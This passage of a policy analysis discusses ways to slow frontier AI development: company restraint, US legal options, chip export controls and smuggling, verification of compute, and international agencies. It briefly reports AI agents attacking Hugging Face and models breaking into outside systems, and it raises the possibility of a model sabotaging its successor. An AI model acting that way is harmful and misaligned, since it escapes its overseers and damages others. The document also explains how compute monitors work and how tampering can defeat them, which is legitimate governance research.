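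The six weeks could also be worth more than the days of delay they produce if Anthropic uses them to protect its model. The AI Futures Project warned that American companies could not yet keep out hackers working for a foreign state, so a rival might steal a new model soon after they built it. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and six weeks of security work made theft 10 percentage points less likely, the work would preserve about 18 days of lead on average, several times more than the delay itself achieves.

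The remaining value of voluntary restraint depends on whether other companies follow. Amodei calls his theory of how this happens the "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the technique but points out that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race faster for capability. If Anthropic's best standards are still inadequate, as he thinks, spreading them does not justify the faster race.

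The events of September offer some support for Amodei. Days after Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI did the same, and 17 days after his essay the White House asked six companies in its accord to accept outside auditors. But several companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and politicians were demanding action, so the government might have asked for auditors anyway. Practices that companies copy voluntarily are also likely to be easy for them to adopt, and nothing comparable happened with limits on speed.

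### Pacing by law

A government can impose limits that companies cannot agree on among themselves. Hobbes's subjects had to create a sovereign before anyone could enforce their promises, but American companies already have a government that can do this. They don't need to trust each other if a regulator will punish any that cheats. The redundancy objection is therefore weak against domestic law, which depends much more on the government's willingness to act than on agreement among companies. Trump said at the signing of the accord that the companies should police themselves.

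The AI Futures Project set out four options for American law and suggested introducing them roughly in order of difficulty. The easiest is a temporary pause, in which the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Compliance would be relatively simple to check, and the government could order the pause with almost no preparation. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

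Under the next option, companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent to make models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its products would therefore fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The forecasters still assume that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. Companies could also cheat by buying data that other firms had generated with AI, so the rules would ban such purchases.

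Alternatively, the law could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This extends Anthropic's 14-day wait. The public would get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, and a model would have no chance to sabotage its successor until the wait ended. The rule would also burden companies little if AI research does not accelerate much, so people who doubt the acceleration would have less reason to object. The project would adopt either this rule or the compute shares, but not both.

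The last option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an irreversible disaster, and the government would stop any company that exceeded the limit. The project's example is 1 per cent a month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months have a combined chance of disaster of about 42 per cent. If the slowdown stretches the dangerous period to 30 months, the monthly limit has to fall to about 0.6 per cent to keep the total near 40 per cent. The forecasters would accept these odds only because they put the risk of a full-speed race at 75 per cent.

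They consider a limit on risk the best of the four if the government runs it well, because it slows companies only where slowing makes them safer. Fixed shares of compute slow progress mostly early on, when models are still fairly weak and the extra time is worth less. But a risk limit needs skilled assessors who can resist pressure from rich companies, and an unscrupulous government could use doubtful estimates to punish a company it disliked. It is much harder to fake whether a company has used 70 per cent of its compute on customers. The project would therefore start with rules that auditors can check by counting. Lifland criticised Amodei for preferring to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, because that requires the same difficult judgements.

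In the meantime the forecasters wanted the government and the companies to run pilots, especially of a rule reserving 5 to 20 per cent of compute for safety research. They disagreed about whether to slow down sharply at once, but all favoured a moderate trial so that officials and auditors could learn how to run a stricter system. By December Lifland was arguing that AI research should pause immediately and that the United States should then try to negotiate with China. If that failed, he wanted research to resume as slowly as possible without the United States falling behind.

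## Controls on computing power

Any limit on AI development needs something that outsiders can measure, and most proposals measure compute. Researchers can take ideas to a rival company, and anyone with access can copy code in seconds, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model, a leading chip costs about $40,000, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity.

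Very few firms can make these chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the steps in the supply chain that depend on the fewest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the work of joining them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. With so few factories to watch, inspectors could follow each new chip from production to a registered data centre, and governments could stop production altogether if that failed.

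The cooperation governments need depends heavily on how they use this control over chips. One country with a few allies can refuse to sell chips to a rival. Any government can make its own companies report large training runs. Rivals need to agree with one another only if they want to check each other's chips and data centres.

### Keeping chips from China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. In January 2025 President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to require export licenses for advanced chips worldwide. President Trump's administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. It has since approved sales to China of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, but not of Nvidia's newest chips.

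Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. The White House has said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips in Thailand. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from renting chips to get around the limits on sales.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires suppliers anywhere in the world to obtain a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit), and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve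 Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company is the final recipient.

Early evidence of the rule's effect comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the launch into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same pressures. Both articles appeared within days of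 the rule taking effect, so they reflect what the companies feared.

Controls on chips have a longer record. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But the United States can use only about ten times as much as China, because China also buys permitted chips, smuggles banned ones, rents chips abroad and may order from TSMC and Samsung through front companies. IFP attributes an American lead of about eight months to this tenfold advantage, and thinks that an advantage of well over a hundredfold would add several months more. By that estimate, chip controls extend the lead by less and less as the advantage in computing power grows. An American industry estimate puts the gain from stopping distillation at about seven months. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers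 would have built without the controls, so the effect of the controls is uncertain.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The true figure could plausibly be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

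Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips named in indictments and news investigations (nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents), discounted the allegations that might be false, and scaled up the result on the assumption that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China, where reselling the chips is legal, by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

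The controls have done more to limit what China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as China produced for it, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Chinese factories also lack the best machines for printing circuits, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

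The redundancy objection largely doesn't apply to these controls, because they don't depend on China's consent. They need cooperation among the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and the rivalry with China would continue even if those five cooperated perfectly. Partial controls also work, since each chip kept out of China adds a little to the American lead. But a longer lead only allows a longer American slowdown and doesn't require any company to slow down.

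### Do export controls make an agreement harder?

The controls may still damage the chances of a later agreement. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported in July that tensions were rising over allegations that Moonshot had used controlled chips and copied American models. So far the damage seems limited. The two governments began a dialogue on AI risks in September, and Trump met China's leader in Shenzhen soon after the November rule came out.

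Export controls would also make inspectors' work harder in two ways. First, they have encouraged China to build its own supply chain. When the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. As Chinese production grows, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC and its suppliers. Second, smuggling leaves a large stock of chips with owners who have good reason to hide them.

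The controls give Washington something to trade. It could offer to license chips for data centres that accept inspection, much as members of the ozone treaty traded CFCs only with countries that followed its rules. On Epoch AI's projections, the offer would remain valuable for the rest of the decade. But Washington has already approved H200 sales without obtaining any limit on AI development in return. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimates that these sales could bring China 700,000 to 900,000 H200s, about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in a year. China has so far shown little interest in them. Congress could also make the trade harder. IFP supports a bill that would write the ban on the most advanced chips into law. This would stop a president from allowing sales without getting anything in return, but also from offering the chips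 quickly in a negotiation.

IFP argues that a larger lead would give the United States more leverage. The missile talks suggest that this leverage is limited, since the Soviet Union accepted a freeze only after it had caught up. China may likewise refuse any deal that keeps it well behind the United States. The United States would then have to offer China enough chips to make a limit attractive, giving up part of the lead it had gained through the controls.

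### Reporting at home

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to collect information privately from frontier developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

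A government can introduce such rules whatever its rivals do, so the redundancy objection is as weak here as it is against other domestic laws. The reports would also prepare a country for inspection, because a government cannot declare its chips if it doesn't know where they are. IFP wants the Commerce Department to build a registry of AI chips from chipmakers' sales records, partly for this purpose.

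### Checking a rival's chips

Mutual checking needs much more cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out one of the most detailed schemes. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Enforcing this would require counting the world's AI chips, locating them, confirming what they are used for and detecting any that someone has hidden.

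Inspectors could start counting new chips soon, because they would have to watch only a handful of factories. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, mostly from public information. Epoch could link another 1.1 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

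Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched about 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for the largest data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends physical inspections, which could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing another practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a plant with its design drawings. At a data centre, this could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

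Confirming what chips are being used for is the least developed step. Operators use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and a treaty might ban the first and allow the second. Training draws power in a different pattern from running models, so an inspector might tell them apart with a power meter, without seeing the operator's code. In earlier studies, software trained on labelled examples recognised training with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, but it missed a large share of some kinds of disguised training.

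Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the electrical current of one Nvidia chip while it did only permitted work, then set the monitor to flag any current that looked different from the recording. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator has tampered with the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which inspectors will notice. Kimpson also tested only one chip running a small model, whereas a frontier training run links tens of thousands of chips, and he did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

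Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips so that both sides can check it later, but so far it is only a schematic design. Some chips already contain secure areas that can certify which code they ran, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these need more research before governments could rely on them. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the declared work and compare the results, to deter false declarations.

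If all these methods fail, inspectors can check that a data centre is switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as reliable. For now, then, rivals could verify a complete shutdown more easily than a modest slowdown. IFP similarly argues that without better tools, an agreement to pace AI development could in practice become an agreement to pause it.

### Hidden data centres

If inspectors track every new chip, a cheater can use only chips it hid when the agreement began. Smaller sites are harder to find. The 2025 draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives rough estimates of this difficulty. The table lists them with the time each site would need to break the agreement's limit, assuming H100s running at half their peak speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, with no loss from linking them.

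| H100s at the site | Can investigators find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time for an equally capable model once training is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 4 months | 12 days |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 10 weeks |

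A site of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks, and it is uncertain whether anyone would find it. The chips smuggled into China would fill about 660 such sites. A cheat could also train one model across several small sites linked over the internet. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats tracking chips as more reliable than searching for buildings. Informants could also help, since even a small data centre needs staff, suppliers and electricity. But Koopmanschap and Barten found that AI treaty proposals focus much more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones, and they expect detection to be the first part of any scheme to fail.

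Two governments that could carry out all these checks would still need them, because the joint AI project a critic might propose instead would require more cooperation. The governments would have to share their best methods and agree on who controls the result, while an inspector needs to report only whether the other side is complying. Even inspections are hard to accept, because inspectors could learn secrets, as they could at missile bases.

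Partial controls on computing power would be easier to agree on. Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission, as they could count missile silos in 1972, so two rivals could limit the number or size of these sites without admitting inspectors. This would slow the most expensive training runs. But satellites would not show what the permitted sites were doing, and companies might spread their chips over many smaller buildings.

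### Cheaper training

The main objection to any limit on compute, illustrated in the last column of the table, is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. IFP puts the improvement at tenfold a year or more. A limit that blocks a dangerous model one year may allow it the next. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each reduction brings more owners and smaller sites under the rules.

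How long a limit lasts depends on its initial margin and on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous system would need 100 times as much computation as the largest site that could stay hidden would have. If the computation needed falls tenfold every year, a hidden site could build the system after two years. If it falls only threefold every year, the limit lasts a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, covering secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips and the spread of dangerous knowledge. Checking research is harder than counting chips, since a few researchers can make progress without a large building. However, they need chips to test their ideas on a realistic scale,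 so a limit on compute also slows the search for more efficient methods.

The objection is weaker against export controls, which are meant to preserve a lead. More efficient methods help the country with the most chips as well as its rivals, so an American advantage in compute can still produce better American models even when everyone's models improve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems, which seems to show how much a company can achieve with fewer chips. But Moonshot's critics allege that it did so partly by distilling American models, in which case it also relied on American compute.

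### Building the tools before anyone agrees

IFP does not think the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown yet, but it wants the government to prepare for one by developing verification tools now, in case the risks become serious. By its account, barely 50 people in the world work on verification, and most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes.

IFP's main proposal is a consortium of government, industry and charitable donors, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The consortium would lend researchers hardware, because a single rack of advanced servers can cost more than $3 million. It would then build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small groups of chips, sign mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for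 cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. Intelligence agencies would learn to track foreign compute on their own, and American officials would use the new dialogue with China to discuss which checks each side might accept.

Kimpson's experiment suggests that such work can create capacity quickly. Earlier in 2026, the published methods still missed some disguised training, but by November his monitor caught every disguise he tried. Nuclear testing provides an older precedent. The US government began its Vela research programme on detecting nuclear explosions in 1959. The test ban of 1963 covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, partly because nobody could yet detect them reliably without inspections.

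Better tools supply only part of the capacity to coordinate. They can't make a government want a limit, and they can't punish a government that breaks one, as the nuclear agency found in North Korea. Both sides also have to trust the tools. IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may have less confidence in tools that Washington helped to develop, but it would rather start quickly than wait for other countries to join. That choice would work well for domestic rules but is riskier for an agreement with China, because Beijing is unlikely to accept an American device in its data centres until its own engineers have taken one apart.

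## An international agency for AI

Rivals might accept inspection equipment from an international agency more readily than from each other. But inspection is only one of the jobs proposed for such an agency, and some of the others need far less cooperation. Most of the ideas took shape in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a political subject. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies: a commission to report on the science, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. Other proposals called for an agency that would build the most advanced AI itself and forbid anyone else to do so.

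### Reporting on the science

An agency that only reports needs almost no cooperation. Governments appoint experts and receive their findings, and any government can ignore findings it dislikes. The UN General Assembly created such a body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February over US objections.

The panel has worked quickly. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments were due in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum on AI policy. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. In September the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026),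 a brief on the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that stopping one such incident does not show that people can reliably control these agents.

Agreed facts help most when governments would act if they believed the danger was real. Barrett and Dannenberg found that players cooperate much better when they know where a catastrophe begins, but the panel can't tell governments where that point is. Its brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign of safety. The panel also needs governments to trust it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies lose authority if they neglect either scientific independence or political legitimacy.

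### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check that each country had written them into law and could enforce them. For example, a country might have to license anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations or runs a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

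Civil aviation works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits governments against them, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Governments enforce the standards, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet them. A country with a large market can do this without waiting for others, as ports could when they detained oil tankers. Certification therefore needs at least a common standard among the regulators of a few large markets, and Trager and colleagues suggested starting with a small group if necessary.

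Members of such a group might be tempted to keep trading with outsiders. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that ignored the import ban would lose its own certificate. Suppose 50 of 100 countries have certificates and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5, as in the earlier model. A member that makes an exception for one outsider regains 0.5 but loses its trade with the other 49 members, worth 24.5. But the rule does not stop a member from changing sides altogether, because trade with all 50 outsiders is worth 25. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could unravel if a few key markets left.

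The redundancy objection is weak against certification, because governments can agree on safety rules and still compete hard, as they do in aviation. But certification would be harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft, since customs officers can turn back an aircraft part more easily than a piece of software. The scheme also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so it would not restrain the competition that most worries the US and Chinese governments.

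No organisation certifies countries yet, but one network is working on the tests a certifier would need. Several governments have set up institutes to evaluate advanced AI, and in 2024 these institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in July 2026, at about the time it completed its first guidance on best practice. Developers and governments are free to disregard the guidance.

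China is not a member of the network and has founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders, and describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no power to inspect or penalise members. The most concrete offer at the launch was China's promise of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

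WAICO could include poorer countries in discussions that the institute network mostly excludes them from, but it could also become the centre of a rival bloc. If it began to certify countries against Chinese standards while the network's members used their own, the world might split roughly in half, the situation in which the threat of lost trade is least effective. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) took the summer's meetings as a sign that the two sides were drifting apart, although the American and Chinese governments opened a bilateral dialogue on AI risks that September.

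### Inspectors

An agency that inspects data centres and enforces limits needs the governments of the leading developers to agree on a limit, admit inspectors, and accept some penalty for breaking it. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a proposal that would apply the penalty through the chip trade, allowing only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices to accumulate large amounts of compute. The countries that make the chips would have to enforce this restriction, and would lose some sales by doing so.

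The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both Cold War superpowers wanted to succeed. Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests in AI align as closely. Ho and colleagues thought it would be "highly difficult" to monitor AI adequately across major geopolitical divides, and three years later researchers are still building prototypes of the monitoring tools. The great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and small states, so the United States and China might agree to inspect other countries before they agreed to inspect each other. Such an agency could slow the spread of dangerous AI, but the United States and China would keep racing each other.

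Beijing would trust neutral inspectors more than American ones, but a multinational staff makes trade secrets more likely to leak. To reduce that risk, Trager and colleagues would leave each country's companies to its own regulator and have the agency audit the regulator. This works against a careless company, but not against a government that wants to cheat.

Supporters disagree about what should come first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an online essay, argues that governments should agree now on red lines (things no AI developer may do) and create an inspectorate later. It reports that the chief executives of the three leading AI companies called for international oversight at a summit in India, where Altman and Hassabis both favoured an equivalent of the nuclear agency. That agency came eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the essay claims the treaty came first.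 The ozone treaty is a better precedent for the essay's argument, because governments signed a general convention first and added limits, expert panels and funding later.

It is hard to judge so soon whether today's bodies could grow into an inspectorate. None appears to have gained a formal power since its founding. The institute network is two years old, the UN panel 15 months and WAICO less than five months, whereas the nuclear agency took four years to adopt its first inspection rules. But the nuclear agency's founding statute already gave it a right to inspect, which its later rules widened, and the AI bodies have no such right. They have gained experience, though. The UN panel has gone from a general survey to a brief on a particular incident, and the institutes have gone from holding meetings to agreeing on methods. IFP wants the institutes to work together on verification as well,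 which would give them some of the skills that inspectors need.

The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Office that oversees companies across 27 countries. But those countries already shared a legislature and a court, so its example is weak evidence of what the United States and China could build.

### Building AI together

The most ambitious proposals use the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A discussion under *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the name. They vary widely and include a testing institute, a publicly funded rival to the big companies and a joint developer of frontier models.

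Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. Only one laboratory in the world, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require cloud companies to block them, and verify one another's enforcement. The laboratory would start with systems no more capable than those of 2023 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would move on to more powerful systems only if it succeeded, and would share the benefits among its members.

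CERN had a much easier task than MAGIC would. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members had little reason to fear how their partners might use them. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, vet its scientists, divide its research into compartments and threaten leakers with prison, so it has more in common with the Baruch Plan than with CERN.

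The redundancy objection is strongest here. A government that joined would have to give up its own frontier development, trust its rivals to do the same, and hand its most valuable technology to a laboratory that those rivals partly controlled. Governments willing to do all this could stop racing without a laboratory. The proposals more or less concede this. *Taking control (2023)*, a companion plan, explains that MAGIC could avoid a dangerous race "thanks to the global compute cap". Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether the ban was politically feasible. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would impose national bans, join them into a treaty, and then found the laboratory. On that path, the members would have stopped racing each other before the laboratory opened.

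At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so", and said he had long dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The question assumed that the other companies had already agreed to pause, and getting that agreement is the hard part.

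Defenders of a joint laboratory can reply that people who work side by side learn what their rivals are doing on shared projects, and a country that kept its best researchers at home would attract suspicion. But a secret project would be somewhere else, so members would still have to track chips and search for hidden data centres.

A better reply is that if every member receives what the laboratory discovers, each has less to gain by getting there first and more to lose by being expelled. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms inspections shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, a deal worth 10 to a government deterred a secret programme only if inspectors had at least a 44 per cent chance of catching it. If the laboratory's benefits raised the value of the deal to 30, a 7 per cent chance would be enough. A joint laboratory could therefore make an agreement possible when inspections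 were too weak to enforce a simple halt.

The laboratory would also train scientists who could help a secret programme at home. If their knowledge raised the programme's yearly chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent, inspectors would need a 61 per cent chance of catching it, more than if the laboratory did not exist. MAGIC's compartments and background checks are meant to prevent this, but the more they hide from members, the less members can see of one another's work.

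Governments could also share benefits without developing frontier AI together. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the laboratory's first results to come from narrow systems built for particular scientific problems, such as curing diseases. Their ban would not cover most such systems, so rivals could fund them jointly without pursuing advanced AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain over peaceful nuclear technology.

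A simple halt includes no plan for ending it. If cheaper training eventually defeats a ban, the race resumes with no safer methods than before. A joint laboratory could use the halt to look for those methods and give members an agreed way to move forward. This is a good reason to want a laboratory after a halt, but it doesn't show that founding one would cause a halt. Governments could also pool only their safety research, as Ho and colleagues suggested, which would need much less trust. They warned that such a project might struggle to get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they could do more good.

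*A CERN for AI is a distraction* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Its author would support a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, but thinks their chief executives have "way too much ego for this". Governments might instead fund a new public laboratory, but the author expects it to lag two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they pause, so it would spend public money without slowing anyone.

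### Starting among allies

Allies could start an international project without their rivals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first commercial communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to carry out the project and ban frontier training outside it.

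The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders. These precautions guard against the United States seizing the project, and they show how much distrust even close allies would have to overcome.

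The plan requires far less cooperation than MAGIC, and it could end the race among Western companies. A national law could do that too, as the options for pacing American companies showed. The allied project would add some foreign control over American AI and, by pooling chips and talent, perhaps a longer lead over China. Forethought admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and proposes to reduce the danger by offering benefits to any country that stops training frontier models. These countries would receive cheap access to the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 per cent of equity set aside for them, half of it divided equally and half by population. China would get about 1 per cent of the total equity. It could buy more by joining, but only from the 23 per cent left for sale. A government that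 expects to compete for the lead in AI is unlikely to accept these terms.

If China refuses, the effect depends on how it reacts. Suppose that American companies would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 18, and that the allied project would reach it in ten. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead grows from six months to eight, and the allies can pause for longer without losing it. If Beijing responds by merging its own companies and gets there in 15 months, the lead shrinks to five. Even if the allies use their whole lead to pause, China reaches the capability three months sooner than it would have without the project.

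Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found it unclear how a single project would affect the race with China, but guessed that the race would probably intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. It would also be politically difficult to slow down a project that governments had sold to voters as a way to beat China. The note judged a single project probably harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Nobody has tested these guesses, but the 2026 plan makes a more intense race more likely, since it calls for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

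Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, urged middle-sized economies to build frontier models together so that they would not depend on American or Chinese ones. They estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, and projected that the leading computing cluster would cost more than $20 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* would start with European countries and partners such as Britain and Canada. In a smaller effort already under way, about 30 researchers and officials from institutions in countries including Switzerland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates met in Paris in May to plan a shared model, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*.

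These projects may make their members more independent, but they would add a competitor to the race. If one succeeded, any agreement to slow down would have to include it. The middle powers may have more influence as suppliers. Forethought suggests that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment unless Washington shared control of AGI. They could use the same threat to demand a limit on training, without having to build a laboratory.

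## A treaty to pause or halt advanced AI

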